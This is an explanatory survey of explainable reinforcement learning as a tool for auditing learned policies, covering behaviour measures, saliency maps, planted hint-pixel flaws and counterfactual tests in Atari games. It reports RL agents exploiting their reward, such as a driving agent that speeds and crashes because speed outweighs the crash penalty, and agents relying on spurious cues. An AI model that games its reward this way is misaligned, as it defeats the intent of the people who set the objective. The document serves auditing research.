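# Explainable Reinforcement Learning and Policy Summaries as Tools for Auditing Learned Policies

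## What an auditor needs to know about a learned policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Researchers have used the method to produce agents that play video games, control robots and drive simulated cars. The agent learns its strategy during training, and people cannot easily read that strategy afterwards because it is usually stored in the weights of a neural network. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to put these strategies into a form people can understand. An auditor, who did not train the agent but must judge whether its behaviour is acceptable, might want such an explanation.

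The standard formal description of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars on a stretch of road. The agent takes an action, then a transition rule, which may involve chance, determines the next state, and a reward function determines the reward. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can be deterministic, picking one action per state, or stochastic, giving every action a probability. If the agent receives only partial information about the state, that information is called its observation.

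Training aims at a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The action value, or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-by-six grid as a test environment, with rewards of 10 for a large treasure, 1 for a small one and −5 for a pit. Suppose that a small treasure lies one step to the left of the agent and a large one four steps to the right, and that the run ends at either. Going left has an action value of 1. Going right gives a reward of 10 at the fourth action, so with γ = 0.99 its action value is 0.99³ × 10, or about 9.70.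 With γ = 0.3, which is one of the defects the paper suggests planting in an agent, that value falls to 0.27 and the agent goes left. The value of 9.70 also depends on the policy continuing to the right. If it stepped into a pit at its second action, the same first step would be worth 0.99 × (−5) = −4.95.

Agents have to learn these values from experience. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a common algorithm for this, Q-learning. After every step, Q-learning moves the estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′.

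### Why a high return does not settle the matter

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, trained an agent to drive on a simulated four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead of it. The reward at each time step was −1 for a collision, plus up to 0.4 for speed (nothing at 20 metres per second or below, the full amount at 30 or above), plus up to 0.1 for keeping right. Over the first million time steps, the agent learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rose from 0.04 to 0.37. Survival reached 0.85 by four million steps. After that, the agent learned to speed up and crashed more often, but it gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the crashes.

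Nothing had gone wrong with the training, since the agent did what the reward function rewarded. The same function can give two very different drivers an identical score. Over ten time steps, ignoring discounting and the lane bonus, a car that holds 27.5 metres per second receives 0.3 per step, or 3.0 in total. A car that holds 30 and hits another vehicle on the last step receives 4.0 and loses 1.0, which also leaves 3.0. A developer could raise the penalty for crashing, but can only penalise faults they have thought of, and the auditor usually arrives after training is over.

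Watching the agent helps, but a recording contains only the states that the agent happened to reach, and Rachum and colleagues point out that a trained policy may respond arbitrarily to observations it never encounters. Other faults can't be seen in any single decision. The same paper describes a hypothetical music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of queries with "The Final Countdown". The song is a good one, but it is recommended too often. If the queries are independent, an auditor who inspects ten of them has about a three-in-four chance of seeing the song at most once.

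In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found sets of policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally, for example in which input features they rely on. An auditor cannot tell these policies apart by watching them act in the original environment. Ensembles built from these sets held up better than single policies when conditions changed, which suggests that the members did not all respond to the new conditions in the same way. Such differences in response matter to an auditor who approves an agent for use outside the test environment.

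### Behaviour as a number

What an auditor objects to is usually a pattern, such as driving too close to the car in front. *BXRL* offers a way to state such objections exactly. A behaviour measure is any function

m : Π → ℝ

that assigns each policy in the set Π of possible policies a real number, where a larger m(π) means that π shows the pattern more strongly. The definition follows an account of dispositions by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, from which Rachum and colleagues take four properties: behaviour consists of actions, recurs across many runs, comes in degrees, and has a limited scope, so that situations outside it do not count.

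Their measure of tailgating, for example, takes observations in which the agent's car is close behind another and averages 1 minus the probability that the policy chooses to slow down. A policy that slows down with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such observations scores (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4, and one that never slows down scores 1. The calculation uses only the policy's action probabilities, so it doesn't require a crash or a simulator run.

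This gives "unacceptable strategy" a fairly precise meaning. It is a pattern, measured by m, that the policy exhibits while earning reward and for which m(π) is above the level the auditor would tolerate on seeing it. That level has to come from the auditor, because the definition of m provides only the scale.

Choosing the observations is harder than the tailgating case suggests. One policy may pull out to overtake at 20 metres and another at 10, and a measure built on the 20-metre observation will score the second as if it hardly overtook. A more basic problem for auditing is that someone must already suspect a pattern to write a measure for it. An auditor who suspects tailgating can simply measure it and may need no explanation to detect it. The harder test of explanation methods is whether they help auditors find patterns nobody has thought of yet.

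### Four families of explanation

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input image that most affect the network's output. A policy summary is a short selection of clips, or a text, meant to convey how the agent behaves overall. Reward decomposition splits the reward into named components, such as speed and collisions, and learns separate action values for each. Decision-tree extraction trains a readable tree of tests to imitate the network (distillation) and presents the tree as a surrogate for the original policy. Experiments on fault finding have also used counterfactual states, which are versions of a situation changed just enough that the agent would act differently.

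Surveys sort these methods by scope. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines a local explanation as one that accounts for a single output and a global explanation as one that accounts for the whole model. Saliency maps, counterfactual states and decomposed action values are local because each concerns one state. Summaries and trees are global, although a reader can also follow a tree down to one decision. Saulières counts 176 works that explain the policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. *BXRL* argues that an auditor's question falls between the single action and the whole policy. An explanation of one action may fit only the circumstances of that moment, while an explanation of the entire policy hides the worrying pattern among everything the agent does well.

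### True of the policy, and useful to a person

An explanation can fail an auditor by being false of the policy, or by being true and leaving the auditor no wiser.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the policy. A simple measure of a surrogate's fidelity is the share of states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. Even if that share is 98%, the remaining 2% may be exactly the states in which the agent misbehaves. Milani and colleagues add that such methods still explain the approximation, not the original policy. They also warn against rationalisations, explanations that sound plausible but aren't grounded in how the agent decides, because these can increase trust without justification.

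An explanation is useful if people who have it judge the agent better than people who have only footage. Without the second group, a study cannot separate what the explanation contributed from what anyone would have noticed by watching. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend a "No Explanation" condition in every study. The repair benchmark that Rachum and colleagues propose makes a similar comparison. A language model acting as programmer tries to fix a deliberately broken agent, once with an explanation method and once without, and the method gets credit only for the difference. Rachum and colleagues expect that difference to be negative in at least one case, because a true but irrelevant symptom can lead the programmer away from the cause. If so, a high-fidelity explanation could still do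 harm.

Not everyone wants people in the loop. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods, relies on fidelity and stability, partly on the ground that human evaluation may reward persuasiveness, since people tend to favour simple explanations. That is a good objection to asking people how much they like an explanation. It has much less force against a test with a right answer, where a persuasive falsehood tends to produce wrong answers. (The two camps also use the word "objective" differently. In *XRL-Bench* it refers to measurements that involve no people. For Gyevnar and Towers it refers to what people observably do.)

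### Scoring a judgement

Experimenters often plant a flaw in some agents and leave others sound, so that they know which ones participants should reject. Rejecting a flawed agent is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. Both counts are needed to judge whether an explanation helps. In a hypothetical test of twenty agents, ten of them flawed, participants with footage alone reject seven flawed agents and two sound ones. Participants with an explanation reject nine flawed agents and seven sound ones. The explanation group has more hits, but it is right about only twelve agents, while the footage group is right about fifteen. The explanation made participants more suspicious of agents in general, but no better at telling flawed agents from sound ones.

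Accuracy alone can also mislead. If one agent in twenty is flawed, a participant who approves every agent is right 95% of the time but catches none of the flawed ones.

Chance level is the average score that guessing would produce, which is 50% with two equally likely answers and 25% with four. Scores from small samples vary around that average. Someone who flips a coin for each of twenty agents will get fourteen or more right about 6% of the time. Guessers also favour some answers over others, so a group can look skilled when its preferred answer happens to be correct. The condition without an explanation exposes such preferences, which is another reason to include it.

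Many studies only ask participants how well they understood an explanation or how confident they feel. Gyevnar and Towers argue that such ratings measure opinions about an explanation rather than its practical effect, and that they may vary with the wording of the question and the make-up of the group. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and answers from the same hundred people and found that self-rated ease and understanding did not correlate with accuracy. Confidence is still worth recording alongside the answers, because a mistaken auditor is more dangerous when certain.

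Gyevnar and Towers list five measures of participants' performance in debugging. Participants can predict the agent's next action, which is easy to score but sometimes easy to guess, and reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of actions to reach its goal. They can pick the agent's overall goal from a list, which requires training a separate agent for each goal. They can name its next intermediate goal, although there is no agreed definition of an intermediate goal. They can identify what change to the state would alter the agent's choice. The experimenter can also time participants, which is simple but very noisy. Picking the overall goal is closest to an auditor's work, but none of these tasks involves deciding whether to approve the agent, so the results are only indirectly relevant to auditing.

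### How often anyone has checked

User studies of any kind are uncommon. Towers and colleagues report that the 2024 journal version of the survey by Milani and colleagues covered 74 papers and found user studies in only 16. Saulières finds a similar proportion in a larger and newer selection of papers ending in 2024, where 55 of 238 works, or 23%, include a user study. The survey also gives 55 as the number of works that compare their method with another, which may be a coincidence or a slip. Both counts overstate the evidence of usefulness, because a study that only collects ratings still counts as a user study, and Gyevnar and Towers describe self-reported ratings as the common choice.

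The agents in these studies are mostly small networks that play games. Many of the experiments use emulated Atari console games from the 1970s and 1980s. A typical agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in recent screen images and estimates the value of each available joystick move. The games suit these studies because the score can serve as the reward, training takes little compute by current standards, and most participants can follow what is happening on the screen. An experimenter can also rewrite the reward to produce agents with known aims, as Towers and colleagues did when they trained one Ms. Pac-Man agent to survive and another to lose its life as fast as possible.

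A viewer who knows how Ms. Pac-Man should be played can use that knowledge to judge footage of an agent, but an auditor of an unfamiliar industrial controller may have no such standard. Footage alone might therefore compare better with explanations in games than it does elsewhere, or explanations might be harder to understand when the viewer does not know the task. Experiments on games cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Gyevnar and Towers call toy environments a necessary first step and urge the field to move towards settings closer to real deployment. Rachum and colleagues plan a benchmark that would include simulated data-centre cooling and traffic lights, but their August 2026 paper presents a design without results.

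## Saliency maps and the Atari agents trained on planted hint pixels

Atari agents receive the game as images, so an auditor can ask which parts of the image a decision depended on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) devised a way to compute saliency maps for these agents. They tested it on agents with a planted flaw, so they knew in advance what a correct map should highlight.

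### Blurring one region at a time

Each agent in the paper has a single neural network with two outputs, called the actor and the critic. The actor gives each available action a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into the agent's probabilities of choosing each action. The critic gives one number, V, which estimates the future reward from the current situation. The network also has a memory that carries information from earlier frames.

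At each time step, the method blurs a small region of the current frame, reruns the network and measures how far the outputs move. If the region contains the ball in Pong, the blur smears the ball, and the network has less precise information about where it is. The altered frame is

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

where Iₜ is the original frame, A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask M(i, j) is largest at the chosen pixel (i, j) and fades towards 0 over several pixels. The result is blurred near (i, j) and practically unchanged elsewhere. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because the simpler option, a grey square, adds edges and colour that the network might react to.

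The region's score for the policy is half the squared change in the logits:

S_π(t, i, j) = ½ ‖u − u′‖² = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

Here u stands for the logits with the frame intact, u′ for the logits with the region blurred, and the sum runs over all actions a. The score for the critic works the same way:

S_V(t, i, j) = ½ (V − V′)²

Suppose an agent has three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Blurring a region changes the logits to 1, 1 and 1, so the agent picks each action a third of the time. The logits change by 1, 0 and 1, and the region's score is half the sum of the squared changes, which is 1.

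Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which took 256 reruns of the network for each 80-by-80-pixel frame. They then enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the screen and coloured it blue for the actor and red for the critic, with higher scores brighter.

The procedure can miss two kinds of information that the network uses. It blurs only the current frame, so anything the network already holds in memory stays intact. Blurring also has no effect on a region of uniform colour, so that region scores zero even if the network relies on it being empty.

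### Gradients and masked objects

Before 2018, researchers mostly computed saliency for such agents from gradients, also called Jacobians. The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the absolute values of two gradients,

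|∇ₛ V(s)| and |∇ₛ A(s, a*)|

where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better an action is than the state's average, and a* is the action with the highest advantage. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the horizon, where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map highlighted cars directly in front of the agent.

Gradients take little computation. Greydanus and colleagues objected that the tiny pixel changes a gradient describes need not correspond to anything that could happen in the game, and they found gradient maps hard to read. Their side-by-side pictures support this, but brightness in such pictures is partly a display choice. Greydanus (2017) set it in the code for the comparison, a notebook also titled *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, using constants named "fudge factors". These were 1 and 15 for the gradient maps and 200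 and 100 for the blur maps.

A third approach removes whole objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, painted over one object at a time with the background colour and computed

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where s₀ is the state without the object. Unlike the blur score, w keeps its sign. If moving right is worth 8 with a ghost on the screen and 11 without it, w is −3, and the map marks the ghost as bad for the agent. The method needs only a few reruns per frame, but it scores only objects that a recogniser has found. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the recogniser's templates by hand. For an auditor this is a serious restriction, since a feature that nobody thought to make a template for never receives a score.

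Iyer and colleagues also tested whether people could read the maps. Forty participants watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of object maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. The maps were barely legible, and the task did not involve finding a fault.

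### A score that pools all the actions

The blur score adds up changes in every logit, including those of actions the agent did not take. In the example above, a blur that changed the logits from 2, 1, 0 to 2, 0, 1 would also score 1, although the agent would still choose its preferred action 67% of the time. A blur that raised all three by 1 would score 1.5 and leave every probability as it was, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. (Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.)

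Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) raised this problem in *Explain Your Move* with an example from chess. A program plays a bishop move that traps two enemy pieces. Its queen has no part in the tactic, but existing methods highlight it because removing it changes the value of nearly every move. The paper's alternative, SARFA, gives a feature a high score only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen move relative to the others and has little effect on how the other moves compare with each other.

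Puri and colleagues then gave fifteen puzzles to forty chess players. The players solved 56.67% of the puzzles with no map, 72.41% with SARFA maps, 40.84% with maps scored in the manner of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60% with maps based on the formula of Iyer and colleagues. They therefore did worse with two of the three kinds of map than with no map. These numbers need some caution, because Puri and colleagues describe the Iyer-based maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts their own figures. Solving a puzzle is also a different task from auditing a player.

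Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested fidelity without human participants. They replaced the learned weights of an agent's network with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a great deal once the output layer is randomized, because that layer affects the decision most directly. Across 1,000 states in each of four games, the blur maps changed much less than maps made by covering patches in black. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the learned weights. This suggests that the blur maps changed so little because their score pools the actions. The study used deep Q-networks, not actor-critic agents, but the scoring rule has the same form.

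A pooled score can still identify a region on which the whole output depends, even if it is unreliable about which objects matter to a particular move. The planted flaw was a dependence of this kind, on the region containing the hint pixels.

### The hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues added a few pixels to the top of every frame of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The pixels encoded the action that a strong, previously trained agent (the "expert") would choose. Each action had its own position, and the position for the expert's action was lit. The researchers then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions, which an agent could do from the game itself or from the added pixels alone. The paper calls these agents overfit.

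A second set of agents, the controls, trained the same way but with random values in the hint pixels. These pixels were useless, so the controls had to learn from the ball, the paddle and the other objects in the game. Training stopped after three million frames, when every agent was scoring at or above a human baseline. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play.

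In all three games, the overfit agents' saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels, while the controls' maps highlighted features of the game. This is evidence of the method's fidelity, since it marked the pixels for the agents to which they should matter and did not mark them merely because they were present.

The evidence is weaker than it could have been. Greydanus and colleagues judged the maps by eye, knowing which agent was which, and gave no numerical comparison. They also did not report scrambling the hints during play to confirm that the overfit agents' performance collapsed, so the ground truth rests on how they trained the agents. That is a reasonable basis because the hints gave away the exact answer, but it doesn't show how much these agents also used the ball, which some of their maps highlighted too. Every agent in the test also learned by imitating an expert, whereas an auditor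 would normally expect a bad strategy to arise from optimizing reward.

### Thirty-one students

To find out whether the maps helped people, Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. In a blog post about the work, Greydanus (2017) describes them as engineering students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning. They first watched footage of one overfit and one control agent playing Breakout and answered multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy. The paper gives percentages, from which the head counts follow:

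| | Control agent | Overfit agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | 11 (35.5%) | 15 (48.4%) | 5 (16.1%) |
| Footage with saliency maps | 18 (58.1%) | 8 (25.8%) | 5 (16.1%) |

The students were guessing when they had only the footage, and slightly more of them guessed wrong than right. "Can't tell" was arguably the best answer then, but only five chose it. After they saw the maps, seven more students chose the correct answer and seven fewer chose the wrong one. Those who switched generally explained that the first agent was looking mostly at "the green dots", which were the hint pixels, so the maps probably caused much of the change.

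The size of the effect is much less certain. Every student saw the plain footage first and the maps second, and no control group watched the plain footage twice. Some people change their minds on a second viewing anyway, and adding an overlay before repeating a question suggests that the answer should change. One question may also have revealed the hint pixels. It asked which piece of visual information each agent mainly used, and if the hint pixels were among the options, the students had read about them before seeing any map.

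The published totals don't show how many students switched in each direction. If seven switched from the overfit agent to the control and none switched the other way, a result that lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If twelve switched to the control and five switched the other way, the totals would be the same, but a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

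With the hint pixels highlighted, 21 of the 31 students said that the overfit agent relied mainly on those pixels, but only 18 named the control agent as more robust. At least three students therefore saw what the overfit agent was using but did not conclude that its strategy was weaker. A saliency map can show an auditor that a decision depends on a patch of green dots, but the auditor has to work out that the dots are not part of Breakout and may be missing elsewhere.

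The survey also made the judgement easier than it would be in an audit. Students compared a flawed agent with a sound one and knew from the question that one might be better. An auditor usually has one agent and no sound copy to compare it with. Because the survey used only one pair of agents, it could not measure false alarms.

### An easy flaw to see

Few flaws would be easier to show on a heat map, because the hint pixels stayed in one place, appeared in every frame and were unrelated to the game's objects. Blurring was particularly well suited to revealing them, since the information lay in which position was lit, and blurring destroys that information. An auditor who noticed the pixels in ordinary footage could have covered them and checked whether the score changed, without using a saliency map. In the 2017 workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues called the example "contrived".

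In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues varied how visible the flaw was, using image classifiers instead of agents. They trained networks on pictures in which one class carried a giveaway (a text tag, a striped pattern or a slight blur of the background). To confirm that a network relied on the giveaway, they counted it as flawed only if adding the giveaway to pictures from other classes switched its answer to the giveaway's class more than 85% of the time.

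When the experimenters knew what to look for, saliency methods revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blurred background, and they sometimes pointed to a giveaway that the network did not use. Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. None of the explanation methods was effective for detecting the flaw among participants who had not been told about possible giveaways, and the saliency method did not help even those who had been told. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown flaws of this kind.

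These participants evaluated classifiers rather than agents, and they saw still images rather than videos in which the same patch lights up frame after frame. But the comparison suggests that the hint-pixel result depends heavily on the flaw being conspicuous. A reward-seeking agent may well learn a bad habit that involves no strange object, such as reacting to the right car at the wrong distance. A saliency map would highlight the car whether or not the agent reacted at the right distance.

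### Readings without an answer key

In most of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues apply the maps to agents with no planted flaw and have to interpret what they see. The hint-pixel test shows that the maps can locate a region the network depends on, but it does not validate these interpretations, which are claims about why a region matters and what strategy it serves.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from saliency maps that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent, and they took this as evidence that it was not robust. As the ball approached, little was salient except the agent's own paddle, and once the shot was on its way the ball became salient instead. From footage alone, they had first thought that the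 agent lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed high.

Another possible explanation is that the network's memory already held information from earlier frames about where the ball was heading, in which case blurring the ball in the current frame would change little. Greydanus and colleagues report some support for this in the same paper. When they shrank the values in the network's memory by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, although they warn that the policy may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A direct test would change the opponent's behaviour and see whether the kill shot still worked. Later researchers did alter the game to investigate what Pong agents rely on.

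In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall and send the ball through it, so that it bounces along the top and destroys many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game, but the far left of the wall lit up suddenly in the critic's saliency map and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". The critic only estimates future reward, and during play the actor alone chooses actions. The map is therefore evidence that the expected reward depended on that part of the wall, but it doesn't establish that the agent was aiming there. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) put that claim to a counterfactual test.

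The Ms. Pac-Man analysis comes closest to an audit, because it began with agents that played badly. The saliency maps of several partly trained agents highlighted the corridors, whose appearance changes as the agent eats the dots in them, but not the ghosts or the Pac-Man icon. Greydanus and colleagues suggested that the agents used the corridors to track their own position and could not avoid the ghosts because they were not tracking the ghosts' positions. This led them to examine the reward, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned zero reward rather than a penalty.

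Footage would have shown the agents running into ghosts, but it would not have suggested that the ghosts had so little effect on the policy. The saliency map provided that lead, and anyone could check that the reward rule had no penalty for being caught. This does not establish that the missing penalty caused the problem. An agent that is caught misses out on the dots it would have gone on to eat, so it has some reason to avoid ghosts even without a penalty. Retraining the agents with a penalty would have tested the explanation, but Greydanus and colleagues did not report doing so.

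## Testing what people infer from saliency maps in Breakout and Amidar

Anyone who reads a saliency map has to supply an explanation of what the agent is doing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen, 2020) counted how many such explanations researchers had published and how many of those the researchers had checked. It then introduced a way to check them and tried it on three explanations of its own.

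### Forty-six claims and three checks

Atrey and colleagues began with 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, blur maps, object maps, and maps from networks with a built-in attention mechanism, which weights parts of the image before the network acts. Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus. Forty of them (87%) also proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three were backed by any further experiment.

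Some of the accounts described agents in heavily psychological terms. Yang and colleagues wrote that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly overtaken enough cars. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could disprove this. A narrower claim, that the agent fires at divers as readily as at enemies, would be easy to test.

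The three claims that researchers did test all held up. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and repeated its old moves. They also turned a triangular formation upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. Rupprecht and colleagues generated images for which a Seaquest agent gave a high value to an action they had chosen. Whichever action they chose, many of the images showed an almost empty oxygen meter, although surfacing is the only sensible action when oxygen is that low. They then let the agent play, and it died mainly of suffocation.

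An auditor would want to know about all of these faults. The survey shows that researchers rarely tested their interpretations of saliency maps, but it does not estimate how many were wrong. It also covers a small literature, and more than a third of the claims come from the paper by Yang and colleagues.

### From a bright patch to a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every reading of a map in the same form:

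{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel in Breakout, people infer from the salient bricks that the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and so moves its paddle to hit the ball towards that region. If the agent has learned to identify tunnels in general, the saliency should follow the tunnel when an experimenter moves it.

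An Atari game keeps a game state (the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks), draws a picture from it, and passes the picture to the network. A saliency method alters the finished picture and can produce images that the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues instead altered the game state and let the program draw the result, using Toybox, a re-implementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set each part of the state directly.

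They distinguish three kinds of intervention by what each one changes:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Same | Mirroring a scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Change | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

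The blurring used to make a saliency map is a distortion. "Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for an intervention meant to change one thing that unintentionally changes others. Whether an alteration is fat-handed can depend on the hypothesis being tested. Sliding the Breakout wall sideways preserves the tunnel, so it is a fair test of whether the agent recognises tunnels. It also changes the distance between the tunnel and the ball, so it would be a fat-handed test of whether the agent recognises tunnels near the ball.

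The agents were advantage actor-critic (A2C) networks, which have the actor and critic outputs described earlier but no memory of previous frames. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would work less well on agents with memory. In each test, they made gradient, blur and object maps and measured an object's saliency as the average saliency inside a box drawn around it.

### Moving the tunnel

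Atrey and colleagues slid the whole wall of bricks sideways and expected the tunnel's saliency to stay about the same. Instead, it weakened when they moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the wall. In another test, they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, which keeps the distances between them the same. Neither change restored the original pattern of saliency around the tunnel.

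They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. Its position mattered at least as much as the tunnel itself, although an observer who sees a tunnel form and then light up will tend to attribute the brightness to the tunnel.

This refutes the general claim that the agent had learned to identify tunnels wherever they occur, but the agent may still aim at a tunnel in a familiar place. An agent that always digs on the same side has no reason to learn about tunnels elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues reported the saliency after each change but not where the agent then sent the ball, so they tested the link between saliency and representation but not the agent's behaviour. They also used different agents from those of Greydanus and colleagues, whose networks had memory. The "tunneling mode" interpretation of Greydanus and colleagues' agents is therefore in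 doubt, although nobody has tested it directly.

### Rewriting the score

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the agent has to travel along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the figure that the agent controls. Amidar is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same events, and the score can serve as a kind of clock. Atrey and colleagues proposed that the agent had learned to follow similar paths from game to game by using the score as a guide.

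They changed the displayed number in four ways, ran 50 samples and averaged them over the first 1,000 time steps. The agent earned less reward when the score was wrong, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss varied with the manipulation. The saliency of the score hardly changed. For each manipulation, they correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency, both relative to the unaltered game:

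| What happened to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Went back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Jumped to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Stayed at one number from 0 to 200 all game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

For the gradient maps, the reported correlations lie between 0.26 and 0.29. Even a correlation of 0.274 means that the change in one quantity accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the other. (The paper's text describes the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one manipulation, but its appendix gives the reverse, with only the fixed score falling short of significance. Little hangs on this, because the p-values match a sample of about 1,000 independent observations, and successive steps of a game are far from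 independent.)

The fall in reward is evidence that the agent depended on the displayed score, which the maps correctly highlighted. This matters to an auditor because an agent that relies on the score may fail as soon as the display changes. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or heading for an early death, so a viewer could not have told from them how the agent was using the score or whether that use was still working.

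### Moving the enemies

Watching the same game, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies lit up as they approached the player. The natural reading is that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and was avoiding them successfully. They first checked the impression itself by recording the distance and the object saliency of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames. If nearer enemies were brighter, the correlation would be clearly negative. For four of the enemies it was −0.036, 0.119, −0.275 and 0.047. (The table gives −0.298 for the remaining enemy, but the p-value beside it fits −0.030, so a digit has probably gone missing.)

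They then moved salient enemies closer to or farther from the player. The correlations between distance and object saliency now ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was statistically significant.

The results for blur maps are less clear. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation there either, but in their figures all five enemies were somewhat brighter when nearer during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. So a person watching blur maps might have noticed a real but weak pattern. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlation was −0.126 for one enemy and between −0.008 and 0.132 for the other four. Judging by the p-values, each of those four results rests on little more than 100 cases, but together they are hard to reconcile with a true effect as strong as the one in ordinary play. Most of the correlation in ordinary play probably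 came from something else that changes as enemies approach, such as where on the board these encounters happen.

The result means only that an enemy's brightness on the saliency map was a poor guide to how close the enemy was. The experiment did not measure whether the agent dodged nearby enemies, and the agent may have done so competently.

### What the tests refuted

Atrey and colleagues refuted three inferences from saliency maps about A2C agents in Breakout and Amidar. They found that saliency on a tunnel did not mean the agent recognised tunnels in general, that saliency on the score did not reveal how the agent was using it, and that saliency on enemies did not mean the agent was tracking their distance. They chose which inferences to test after watching their own agents, so the results are weak evidence of how many of the 46 published claims are false.

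People can draw false conclusions from a saliency map even when it is correct about the network. Suppose a Breakout network's preference for moving left rises when bricks are missing from the three leftmost columns, and missing bricks elsewhere have no effect. Blurring a gap on the left lowers the logit for "left" by 1, which gives the region a score of ½ × 1² = 0.5 under the blur formula, so the map correctly highlights it. A viewer who concludes that the agent aims for tunnels is mistaken, because a tunnel on the right would not affect the network.

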